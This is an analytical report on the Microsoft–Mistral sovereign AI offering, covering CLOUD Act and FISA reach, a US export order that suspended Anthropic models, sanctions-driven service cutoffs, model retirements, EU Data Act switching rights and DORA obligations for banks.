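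Mistral doesn't notify customers of every change to its list of suppliers that process personal data. Schneider (2025), in *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA*, found that in February 2025 Mistral added the United States to the places where Google's cloud could process personal data for it. Previously, the only location was Ireland. In the same revision, Mistral replaced its promise to report "any changes" to the list with a promise to report new or replacement suppliers. Google was already on the list, so Mistral would no longer have to report a similar extension. European customers can detect such changes by saving a copy of the list and comparing it with the current version from time to time.

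### Data on the customer's own servers

On Azure Local, the customer makes most of these decisions. The table compares the two local routes with the cloud routes, leaving out legal reach for now.

| | Foundry | Copilot Studio | Connected Azure Local | Air-gapped Azure Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The customer's geography, or wider with Data Zone and Global deployments | Microsoft's systems, then Mistral's, with no residency commitment from Microsoft | The customer's site, with sign-in and machine records in Azure | The customer's site, with billing and support records in Azure |
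| Staff access | Microsoft reviewers, for flagged prompts | Potentially staff at Microsoft, Mistral and Mistral's suppliers | The customer's staff, and Microsoft's if the customer lets them in | The customer's staff |
| Keys | Microsoft, plus an optional customer key for stored data | No customer-held keys in Mistral's addendum | The customer | The customer |
| Retention and training | Storage depends on the features used; no training without permission | Probably 30 days at Mistral; training possible unless the customer opts out | The customer decides | The customer decides |

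An air-gapped customer also has to produce its own evidence of who used which data. According to IO+'s *Microsoft and Mistral deepen ties for European AI sovereignty*, it needs local logs that nobody can alter undetected, because no cloud service is recording that use. Without such logs, a hospital could keep outsiders away from its data but would have very little control over how its own staff used it.

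### How a US order reaches a server in Europe

In 2013, US prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and the case reached the Supreme Court. Before the court could decide, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018. Under the Act, according to Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*, US authorities can compel a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is located.

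The argument for applying this to a European customer's data runs as follows:

1. Microsoft is an American company, so US courts have power over it.
2. An investigator who wants the content of a document asks a judge for a warrant and has to show reason to believe that a specified account contains evidence of a crime. For basic account details, a subpoena is enough.
3. The court considers whether Microsoft possesses the data, looks after it for someone else or has the power to obtain it. If so, a server's address in France is no defence.
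4. Microsoft can ask the authorities to go to the customer instead. It can also challenge the order, for instance because it conflicts with another country's law.
5. If the challenge fails, Microsoft has to comply.

The fourth step gives European customers less protection than it may appear to. American judges can weigh a foreign country's interests under comity, the principle of respect between legal systems. But the CLOUD Act's own procedure for such challenges applies only to countries that have a data access agreement with the United States. According to Microsoft's report, Britain and Australia have one, while the EU is still negotiating. For an EU customer, Microsoft would therefore have to rely on the older, general principle of comity, which leaves more to the judge.

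The Act can also reach foreign companies. Microsoft argues in its briefing that it covers any provider with "minimum" contacts with the US economy, possibly including a foreign firm that only sells online there. Microsoft has an interest in making this point because it weakens the case for European competitors. European states have similar powers. De Bilbao reminded the inquiry that a 2023 EU regulation lets authorities in one member state order cloud providers to produce evidence regardless of where they store it.

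US intelligence agencies can also obtain data under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which allows the government to demand the communications of specific foreigners outside the US. A special court approves the programme once a year, so the government doesn't need a separate warrant for each person. De Bilbao told the inquiry that any demand for content requires a judge and evidence of a serious crime. Those requirements apply to a criminal warrant under the CLOUD Act, but not to a demand under Section 702.

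### What Microsoft told the French parliament

Legal reach became a prominent issue in France on 10 June 2025. For that day's hearing on public procurement, the Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector, as witnesses. PPC Land reports that senators asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. He replied, "No, I cannot guarantee" it (translation by All About Industries).

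Carniaux was describing what the law requires, not a policy of cooperation. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits it would have to let Trump spy on EU data*, the witnesses said Microsoft resists unfounded requests but has to comply with valid ones. ActuIA quotes the practical consequence: "If we are compelled, we provide the data." TechRadar reports that the witnesses also said the company had never received a US request for information stored in Europe.

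Eleven months later, Cyrielle Chatelain, rapporteur of the National Assembly's inquiry into digital dependence, asked de Bilbao whether Microsoft would be legally obliged to hand over French data once a judge had approved the request and all appeals had failed. De Bilbao replied that Microsoft contests such requests in court, that it had never disclosed data from a European public administration, and that there had been one case involving a private company in the previous three years. Pressed again, she said she was not a specialist and offered a written answer. Because de Bilbao had not answered yes or no, Chatelain took the answer to be yes.

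De Bilbao said there were two situations in which Microsoft could not supply the data. One was when the customer keeps the encryption keys in its own vault and uses confidential computing. The other was when the data is in a cloud with SecNumCloud certification, a French security standard that also aims to protect customers from foreign law. Orange and Capgemini set up Bleu, a cloud built for that standard, to run Microsoft's software in France. De Bilbao said Microsoft has no shares in Bleu and no operational control over it. Using a French model in Foundry or Copilot Studio does not by itself meet either condition.

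She also told the inquiry that Microsoft does not give authorities its customers' encryption keys. This seems to conflict with UC Today's *Microsoft Hands US Gov’t Encryption Keys*, published four months earlier. It is safest to assume that a court can demand any key a supplier holds, and to keep important keys elsewhere.

### How often Microsoft discloses business data

Microsoft's figures support its claim that these disclosures are rare. In the second half of 2025, it received 190 law enforcement requests worldwide for business, government and school accounts. It had to provide information in 94 cases, and in 45 of those it disclosed content such as emails or files. US authorities received content belonging to three customers based outside the United States whose data was also stored abroad, including one customer in the EU or EFTA.

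Microsoft counted five such customers in the first half of 2025, including one in the EU that was a US government contractor. It counted five more in the second half of 2024 and one in the first half of 2024, none of them in the EU or EFTA. Assuming that no customer appears twice, the two-year total is 14, including two in the EU or EFTA.

These two cases don't quite match de Bilbao's "one case" in three years. She may have been counting only French companies or leaving out the government contractor, but this is unclear from the transcript. The EU case from early 2025 also falls in the same half-year as the assurance to the Senate that no request had ever come for data stored in Europe. The disclosure may have come after the hearing, or the data may have been stored outside Europe.

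Microsoft disclosed no business customer's content from Azure, the service behind Foundry, in the second half of 2025. It did so once in the first half, when an attacker had created the data and the customer agreed to its release. These are the most reassuring figures for a Foundry customer, though they cover a period before most companies had much confidential material in AI services.

Microsoft says in its briefing on the CLOUD Act that disclosures of foreign business content to US law enforcement make up 0.008% of the demands it receives. Most of those demands concern private users of services such as Outlook.com and Xbox, so the percentage is a poor measure of the risk to a bank.

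The law enforcement figures also exclude intelligence orders, which US law lets Microsoft report only in broad ranges and after a delay. For the first half of 2025, Microsoft reported 0 to 499 FISA orders for content, affecting 33,500 to 33,999 accounts. It doesn't break the account total down into private and business accounts. Microsoft may never tell a customer that such an order exists, so a company that has received no notice can't conclude that nobody has asked for its data.

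### What lawyers dispute

A US order can require something that European law forbids. heise online's *Microsoft's sovereignty debacle* bases this argument on the GDPR. Under Article 28, a processor may act only on the customer's instructions unless EU or member state law requires otherwise, and American law doesn't count. Article 48 restricts disclosure to foreign authorities and directs them to mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another for evidence. On this view, Microsoft's European subsidiaries could not lawfully pass on a customer's personal data just because their American parent told them to.

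The opposing argument is that Article 48 still allows data to be sent abroad on the GDPR's other grounds, some of which might apply in a particular case. Lawyers also disagree about what "control" means. In civil cases, some American courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain documents from its subsidiary, and others ask whether it could get them in practice. The second test might be easier to meet than the first for Microsoft's European subsidiary. Either way, an American judge decides whether to enforce the order, and a European regulator can penalise the company only for data it has already disclosed.

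Separate rules determine when a European organisation may send personal data to another country. The simplest basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two such arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance powers. The current one, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023 and covers American companies that have signed up to its rules.

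Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who later chaired the inquiry that questioned de Bilbao, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. The court dismissed his case in September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice. Customers that rely on the framework have reason to check the appeal's status, because they would need another legal basis if the court annulled the framework. The usual alternative is standard contractual clauses, which are terms approved by the Commission, and Mistral's addendum already permits them.

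Transfer law does not block a US warrant. Data transferred lawfully under the framework can still be within reach of American courts, as can data that never leaves Frankfurt. Transfer law also covers only personal data, so it does little to protect a manufacturer's technical drawings.

### One warrant, four routes

Suppose a German machine maker asks Medium 3.5 to summarise a confidential supply contract. US prosecutors suspect the supplier of evading export controls and obtain a warrant for the contract.

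If the company uses Foundry, the prosecutors serve the warrant on Microsoft. Microsoft tries to redirect them to the company and, unless a court forbids it, warns the company. If Microsoft has to comply, the outcome depends on what it has stored. A contract sent to the model in a single prompt may have left no copy in Foundry. A copy probably exists if the developer uploaded the contract as a file, kept the conversation history or triggered a human abuse review. Microsoft can read that copy unless the company's own encryption key prevents it. The original is even easier to obtain if the company keeps it in Azure storage or Microsoft's office software. A warrant for stored data doesn't cover future prompts, so prosecutors would need a different kind of order to monitor those.

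Choosing a German, French or Swedish region doesn't change this analysis, but turning off storage does, because Microsoft can't hand over a document it no longer has.

If the machine maker uses Copilot Studio, prosecutors could seek the contract's contents from up to three companies. Microsoft may hold the contract among the agent's source documents, or extracts from it in a record of the conversation. Mistral may hold the passages it received, probably for up to 30 days. If Mistral ran the model on Google's cloud, Google might hold them as well, though encryption could prevent it from reading them. Prosecutors could serve Microsoft or Google in the United States. They might also try Mistral, which has a subsidiary in California and sells to American customers. Mistral could argue that its French parent controls the data and that a US court should leave the matter to French authorities.

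With connected Azure Local, the contract and the summary are on the machine maker's own servers. Microsoft can disclose what it holds in the cloud, such as sign-in records and reports on the servers' condition. These might reveal who was working and when, but not what the contract contains. Prosecutors could argue that the management link also gives Microsoft control over the servers, since Azure can send commands to them. That argument is weaker than it is for Foundry because Microsoft would have to access the customer's servers remotely and retrieve data it had never held. Microsoft also says the CLOUD Act does not itself require providers to give that kind of technical assistance. A cautious customer can limit what the management link can do, and should check every log before sending it to Microsoft support.

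In the air-gapped form, Microsoft has the customer's name, licence and bills but no connection to its systems. The prosecutors would have to ask the German authorities for help or approach the machine maker itself.

If the machine maker has a factory in Ohio, or a bank has a branch in New York, a US court may be able to order the company to produce its own documents from Germany. Such an order doesn't depend on the CLOUD Act, and disconnecting from Microsoft doesn't prevent it. An air gap protects a company from disclosures by its suppliers, which matters most to organisations with no American business, such as a regional hospital.

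### What a French model or a French data centre changes

A model maker's nationality makes almost no difference to legal reach in Foundry, because Microsoft handles the prompts. A US warrant would have the same effect whether the weights came from Mistral or OpenAI. With Anthropic's models, prosecutors could also serve Anthropic, a second American company.

A French data centre would change control over data less than press coverage of the July deal implied. If Microsoft runs an Azure service on machines it rents from Mistral near Paris, Microsoft still controls the data, and Mistral is one more company with physical access. Microsoft would also have to revise some of its assurances, such as its past statement to customers that its AI platforms are "100% hosted by Microsoft on its own servers", because it would be renting some of those servers.

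If Mistral ran the service itself and Microsoft only sold it, Microsoft might hold the customer's name and invoices but never receive a prompt. The customer would still have to confirm that sign-in, logging and support didn't pass through Microsoft, as they might if the service appeared inside Azure.

Mistral has set a demanding standard for such a service. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, its director of public affairs, told the same National Assembly inquiry that a European legal address isn't enough to make a cloud sovereign. She said foreign entities must not control the company and the data must never be subject to US jurisdiction (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). Mistral meets the first condition fairly comfortably. Mensch, its chief executive, testified that venture capital firms, some of them American, hold less than 30% of the company.

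The second condition is harder to meet. A service that runs on Google's cloud in Ireland doesn't meet it, because Google is subject to US jurisdiction. Using Mistral's own data centres removes that problem, but Mistral also has a Californian subsidiary and American customers, which could be enough to bring it under US jurisdiction on Microsoft's broad reading of the CLOUD Act. A French company that holds the data in France, with no American supplier able to read it, would still be in a much better position to resist a US order than Microsoft is. The machine maker can get that protection only if it buys a service that Mistral runs on its own servers, and the contract should identify the site and every subprocessor that can access the data.

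## Control over operations: who can suspend, change or withdraw the models

Operational control is the power to keep a service running, to decide when it changes and to leave it for another. It is separate from control over data. The machine maker in the last example wants to keep prosecutors from reading a contract, but a different order could tell Microsoft to stop serving the company without requiring access to the contract. A hospital can hold every encryption key, keep every letter in Frankfurt and still suddenly lose access to the model. Its patient data would stay confidential, but its doctors would have to write summaries by hand.

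### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of security partners. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter required it to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note from the law firm Spencer Fane.

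Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers, which the order did not require. Anthropic's older models kept working. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. The company restored Fable 5 to its own services the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave no date for customers using the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft Foundry, only a promise to restore access "as quickly as possible".

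The US Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter rather than changing a general export rule. Such a letter lets it tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. The letter, described in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), threatened criminal and civil penalties. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use Anthropic's models.

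The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says much weaker models could find the same software flaws. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, gave the government's side. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused, as summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

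The legal basis was uncertain. US export controls apply when someone sends a controlled item abroad or releases controlled technology to a foreigner. Users of a hosted model receive answers but never see the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls treating that exchange as a release a considerable stretch, and notes that Commerce has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The regulation Commerce cited also concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners from all countries. Rozenshtein thinks the authority is plausible for the weights and arguably for dangerous outputs, but much less clear for all remote use.

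A company filed a lawsuit on 23 June raising some of these objections, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The order's legality made no difference to customers during those 18 days, because Anthropic complied before disputing it. The damage was limited mainly because the models had been on sale for only three days, too little time for a bank to build anything important on them.

According to Rozenshtein, the restrictions on Anthropic's models were the first time the US had used export controls to limit access to an AI model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A European bank that switched between the two companies that month could have faced access restrictions at both.

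### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, after the court's judges issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Under the order, anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" risked fines and prison. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Microsoft did not answer the agency's request for comment.

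Two weeks later, Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had at no point stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. In February 2026, Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward told British members of parliament that the decision was the court's, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He compared it to Parliament's own IT department deciding who can use a parliamentary email account. The MP Martin Wrigley objected that Microsoft had to follow the sanctions and that this was why Khan lost his account. Milward replied "We did", then repeated that the ICC could switch its own users on and off.

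The two versions conflict less than they seem to, because Microsoft's denial is about the court and the AP's report is about Khan's account. Both sides agree that Khan lost access because of the sanctions. They disagree about who disconnected him, which matters for Microsoft's reputation but less for its customers. Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) explains that American companies cannot legally provide services to a sanctioned person and risk severe penalties if they do. If the court had refused to act, Microsoft would have had to choose between serving its customer and complying with US law.

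The International Criminal Court seems to have taken the risk seriously. According to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*, it is replacing Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source alternative. Washington was reportedly considering sanctions on the whole court at the time. Few hospitals need to worry about sanctions, but a bank with a sanctioned director or a manufacturer with disputed exports has more reason to.

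A supplier can also stop a service without a government order. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees in September 2025 that Microsoft had disabled certain services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing press allegations about how the unit used them. He wrote that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. Many people welcomed the decision, but it shows that a cloud provider can end a service under its own terms as effectively as a government can.

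### Microsoft's promises to Europe

Microsoft had announced its European Digital Commitments on 30 April 2025, two weeks before the AP published its report about Khan. One of the five concerned keeping services running "regardless of geopolitical and trade volatility", in the words of Microsoft (2025). It has three parts:

- If any government orders Microsoft to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, the company will "promptly and vigorously contest" the order, including in court, as Fortune reported.
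- If Microsoft looks likely to lose, it will put continuity arrangements in place. It will store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them.
- It will write the commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says it would take the US to court*.

The third part covers only national governments, so it leaves out most of the customers in the July announcement, including private banks, manufacturers and probably city hospitals. Milward told the British committee that Microsoft would defend its government customers in US courts. Other customers should ask for the same clause in their own contracts, since a blog post gives them little to enforce.

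The first part of the promise is also narrowly worded, covering only orders to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe. The letter to Anthropic targeted two models, and the sanctions on Khan targeted one person. Microsoft might well contest similar orders, but neither kind would clearly trigger the promise as Smith phrased it.

Even when the promise applies, Microsoft would have to obey a binding order until a court suspended it. A judge can do that within days if the company shows that the order is probably unlawful and that waiting would cause serious harm, but American judges tend to defer to the government on national security. Anthropic had about 90 minutes, so a lawsuit could hardly have prevented the interruption, though it might have restored its customers' access sooner.

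The Swiss copies are a slower remedy. The Stack's *Rattled Microsoft promises EU cloud contingency plans* noted that Smith did not specify which code he meant. A partner that received the code would also need servers, engineers who know how to operate Azure, and a way to take over customers' data. Bleu, which was set up to run Microsoft's software in France, would have a head start, but most others would presumably need months. The code would not include any right to Mistral's weights, which belong to Mistral, so a partner that wanted to offer Medium 3.5 or OCR 4 would have to make its own agreement with Mistral.

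### Can US rules reach a French model?

Sanctions can stop Microsoft from serving a customer regardless of who built the model. Because Microsoft is an American company, they apply to everything it sells, so a sanctioned manufacturer would lose access to Medium 3.5 in Foundry as well as to Outlook.

Export controls depend more on the item. In general they cover items that are in the United States or of American origin, and some foreign products that contain American parts or rely on American technology. There is a good argument that Medium 3.5 falls outside them, because Mistral publishes the weights and the rules, as Harvard Law Review explains, exempt software that is already widely disseminated. A government lawyer might respond that Mistral's licence weakens this argument because it excludes large companies.

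OCR 4 is more exposed to US export controls because Mistral keeps its weights private. The US Commerce Department could try to require a licence before Microsoft sends abroad any copy held in the United States, such as one in an Azure data centre in Texas. A copy in Sweden would not be covered on the basis of its location.

American chips could provide another ground for US restrictions. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm King & Spalding, it also applied to weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with US technology. The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

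The July models probably would not have needed a licence under that rule. Medium 3.5 is open-weight, and OCR 4 is a specialised model that fits in one container and almost certainly took far less computing power to train. But the rule shows how Washington could claim authority over a French model because of the hardware used to train it. If a future administration revived the idea, the restrictions could cover a large closed model trained on Mistral's new Vera Rubin GPUs. Even then, GPUs that a European company already owns would keep running, though the company might have trouble getting replacements and software updates.

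Congress may also settle the question of remote access. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that it would let Commerce require licences for remote use of controlled items, which the department does not currently treat as an export. The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Its supporters are concerned with China and Russia, but the June letter used a regulation about military intelligence to cut off every foreigner, so European customers can't rely on a law's stated target to protect them.

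### Version changes, retirements and outages

Most customers will never receive a stop order, but all of them will have to deal with version changes. OCR 4 in Foundry already runs on newer weights than it did in July. An insurer that tuned its software to the old output may get slightly different tables, with no error message. On Mistral's own service, developers can call a model by a name ending in "latest", which Mistral redirects to newer versions. Using a name with a fixed version avoids these changes until Mistral retires that version.

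Microsoft retires models in Foundry in three stages. A "legacy" model has a planned end date, a "deprecated" one accepts no new deployments, and a "retired" one returns an error. For example, according to the dates the two companies published, the July 2024 version of Mistral Large became legacy in Foundry in January 2025 and was retired in May, which gave customers about four months' notice. Mistral also gave users of its own service about four months, but it started earlier and switched the model off at the end of March, about six weeks before Microsoft did.

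Microsoft promised in its 2025 documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a generally available version of an OpenAI model, and 30 days for a preview. A bank should ask whether a similar minimum applies to Medium 3.5, which was still in preview in August 2026. If its risk department needs three months to approve a replacement, 30 days' notice is far too short. Four months would be just enough if the review started promptly.

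A model on the customer's own servers has no retirement date. Microsoft can remove Medium 3.5 from its catalogue, but a copy in a hospital's local registry will still load. The hospital can then decide when to upgrade, but if it waits, it will be running an older model without support.

Outages are the most common reason a service is lost for a few hours. On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration change in Azure Front Door, which directs internet traffic to Microsoft's services, disrupted Azure and Microsoft 365 worldwide for about eight hours. Choosing a European region did not protect customers, because the fault was in a global system. The usual remedy is a credit. A credit of 25% of the monthly bill would give the insurer that pays $262.50 a month for its summaries about $66 for a lost working day.

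### An order to stop arrives overnight

Suppose a German hospital group uses Medium 3.5 to summarise discharge letters. The US government orders Microsoft to stop all services to the group, but sends no order to Mistral. Microsoft complies and challenges the order in court.

| Route | The next morning | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Stopped | Works only if the hospital has moved to another host | The same |
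| Copilot Studio | Stopped, although Mistral's servers are running | The hospital has to rebuild its agent on another platform | The same |
| Connected Azure Local | The model probably answers, but some staff can't sign in | The installation passes its 30-day connection limit | Expired certificates, no updates and no valid subscription |
| Air-gapped Azure Local | Works | Works, without updates | The licence term has ended, and known security flaws remain |
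| The hospital's own copy, licensed by Mistral | Works | Works | Works as long as the hardware lasts |

In Copilot Studio, Mistral hosts the model and could lawfully keep running it, but the agent that fetches documents and sends questions to the model is Microsoft software, so the service still depends on Microsoft.

The connected form of Azure Local fails gradually. Nurses already signed in can continue for a while, and the more serious problems start after the installation's 30-day limit. According to Microsoft's older documentation, virtual machines already running continue past the limit, but administrators can't create new ones. The hospital should also ask whether Microsoft could use the management link to shut the system down on the first night.

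An air-gapped site gives the hospital more time than Microsoft's other three routes, but the licence lasts only one year. If the order came in the eleventh month, the hospital would have a few weeks left. It is unclear whether the software would stop when the licence expired or keep running without a valid one. Milward told the British committee only that Azure Local can run disconnected "over a period of time for certain types of workload".

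Only the option in the last row of the table removes Microsoft from the chain. To use it, a large hospital group needs its own commercial licence from Mistral because of the revenue limit on the public weights. It also needs an operating system and management tools that don't come from Microsoft.

The same order would also stop the hospital's email, its documents in Microsoft 365 and perhaps the sign-in for its patient records. Losing these might disrupt the hospital more than losing the model. A hospital that depends on Microsoft for everything else gains little by protecting only its summarising tool.

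If Washington restricted an American model with an order like the one in June, Foundry customers could switch to Medium 3.5 on the same platform and under the same contract, probably within days, but they would be replacing a leading model with a much weaker one. That may not matter for sorting letters, but a programming team would notice the difference at once.

### Moving to another host

An application that calls Medium 3.5 in Foundry is fairly easy to move, since Mistral sells the same model on its own service. The insurer would have to do roughly the following:

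1. It finds every program that calls the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which advised companies after the June suspension, recommends checking aliases, routing rules and fallback settings as well, because software can send requests to a suspended model without anyone having chosen it.
2. It signs a contract with the new host and has its lawyers check the data terms.
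3. It changes the address, the key and the model's name in its software.
4. It runs its old test letters through the new service and compares the results. The weights may be the same, but the hosts can use different number formats, length limits and content filters.
5. It moves its stored documents and rebuilds the search index that supplies passages to the model.

The third step may take an hour, but the second can take months in a regulated company, so customers can save most of the time by signing the second contract before they need it. A monthly trial with 100 letters to confirm that the alternative works would cost the insurer about 53 cents at Mistral's prices.

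A customer that changes supplier may have to leave a fine-tuned model in Foundry, and would need to rebuild any agent made in Copilot Studio because it relies on Microsoft's own components. OCR 4 customers have fewer suppliers to choose from because only Mistral and its partners can offer the model. Another American cloud would protect the insurer against a technical failure or price rise at Microsoft, but it would be subject to the same US law. Mistral's own service is better protected against a stop order, as long as the request doesn't run on Google's cloud.

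### The EU Data Act

European customers have had a legal right to switch cloud providers since 12 September 2025, when the EU Data Act began to apply. The Act covers "data processing services", which appear to include both Foundry and Mistral's own service. It probably doesn't cover air-gapped Azure Local, since the customer runs that software on its own machines.

Under the Act, a provider may require at most two months' notice before a switch begins. It then has 30 days to complete the transition, while keeping the service running and helping the customer. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider must explain why and may take up to seven months. Afterwards, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. A switch should normally take about three months, or nine in a difficult case.

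Providers may charge for switching until 12 January 2027, but no more than their own costs. After that date, they may not charge for it. A bank that has reserved capacity for several years might still owe a fee for ending the contract early, because the ban covers only charges for the switch itself.

The right to switch providers is weaker for AI than for ordinary storage. Customers can take their "exportable data", which includes what they put in and what the service produced for them, but not anything protected by the provider's or another company's intellectual property or trade secrets, such as the weights of OCR 4. If an insurer tunes Medium 3.5 on its own claims letters, the result combines Mistral's weights with the insurer's data, and the Act does not clearly settle who may take it. The switching rules don't cover services offered only for testing and for a limited time, so Microsoft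 could argue that a model in preview is exempt.

The Act also depends on the provider being free to cooperate. It doesn't help the hospital group after a stop order, because a company that US law forbids to serve a customer can't spend three months helping that customer move. Banks have further exit duties under financial regulation, which push them to prepare in advance.

### Choice among suppliers, or "on their own terms"?

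Patience, the Futurum analyst, reads the July agreement as offering customers choice more than sovereignty, because Mistral is only one of the models Microsoft offers for sensitive work. He argues that companies want several models so that no single vendor's decisions, faults or commercial terms can leave them exposed. He cites the Anthropic suspension as a risk Microsoft "appears to be actively designing around". Futurum discloses that it works with many technology companies, including some it writes about, but its analyst is less flattering on this point than Microsoft's own announcement.

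Smith went further in the announcement, saying Microsoft was honouring its European commitments and giving customers AI "they can operate on their own terms". His colleague Milward argued that customers could trust this because technology is among America's greatest exports, and a company that willingly cut off its customers would not stay in business for long. That is a good reason to think a general shutdown of Microsoft's European cloud is unlikely, but it is less convincing for a narrow order against one customer, which would do the United States very little harm. At the same hearing, the MP Charlie Maynard argued that the US government has "a much bigger stick on Microsoft than anybody else".

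For the two cloud routes, Patience has the stronger argument. Adding Mistral to Foundry gives a bank an alternative when an American model becomes unavailable, and events in June 2026 showed that this is valuable. But Microsoft hosts all the models in Foundry, so a bank that uses models from five laboratories there depends less on any one laboratory but just as much on Microsoft.

Smith's phrase fits the air-gapped form much better. A hospital using that form can refuse an update, stay on an old version and keep working during an outage or a lawsuit, which no cloud customer can do. But it still depends on a one-year licence from an American company, which also decides who may buy the product. Smith wrote in the blog post introducing the commitments that European governments would probably look at additional options, including some that use public money to support home-grown suppliers.

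## What banks, hospitals and manufacturers must be able to show

Companies in regulated industries must satisfy a supervisor that they have their data, systems and suppliers under control, whichever suppliers they choose. Microsoft tells financial customers that they "remain accountable" for complying with the rules when they run important work on its cloud. Hospitals and manufacturers have the same responsibility under their own laws.

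Cole (2026), in *Microsoft and Mistral Are Bringing Sovereign AI to Copilot Studio*, advises buyers to check data residency, jurisdiction, access control, resilience, auditability and exit options. In each of the three sectors, the law requires some of these checks, and the route a customer picks affects how easily it can show that it complies.

### Banks and the Digital Operational Resilience Act

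The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, stock exchanges and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. It makes them responsible for risks from their technology suppliers. Outside companies caused a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual report under the Act, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026).

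The text of the Act, on the EU's law website EUR-Lex, requires a bank to do roughly the following when it buys a service such as Medium 3.5:

1. It decides whether the service supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with the law.
2. It checks the supplier, including how hard the supplier would be to replace and how much the bank already depends on it. If the supplier is outside the EU, the bank also considers how well it could enforce the law there.
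3. It signs a contract that names the countries where processing and storage take place and obliges the supplier to give notice before changing them.
4. It enters the contract in a register of all its technology suppliers, which the supervisor can ask to see.
5. If the function is critical or important, it informs the supervisor of the planned contract, obtains unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and keeps a tested exit plan.

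The EU's three financial supervisory authorities also use the registers to identify suppliers that the whole sector depends on, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. They can designate such a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. Huertas and Schmidt's *ESAs publish first list of critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* reproduces the November 2025 list of 19 companies. It includes Microsoft's Irish subsidiary but not Mistral. It also includes Capgemini and Orange, the companies behind the French cloud Bleu.

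Mistral could join them later. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The officials designated none and gave no timetable.

A supplier's designation may protect a bank less than the bank expects. The overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and issue recommendations. If the supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. Microsoft's group reported revenue of about $280 billion for its 2025 financial year. For a company of that size, the maximum fine would be about $7.7 million a day, or $1.4 billion in total.

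These fines do not apply to a supplier that ignores a recommendation. In serious cases, national supervisors can instead require banks to suspend or end their use of the service, so the strongest measure applies to the customers. The overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority does not object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

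### A bank's loan files

Suppose a bank receives 40,000 loan applications a year, each with about 12 pages of payslips, tax notices and account statements. OCR 4 reads the pages and extracts the income figures. Medium 3.5 then summarises the file for a loan officer, who makes the decision.

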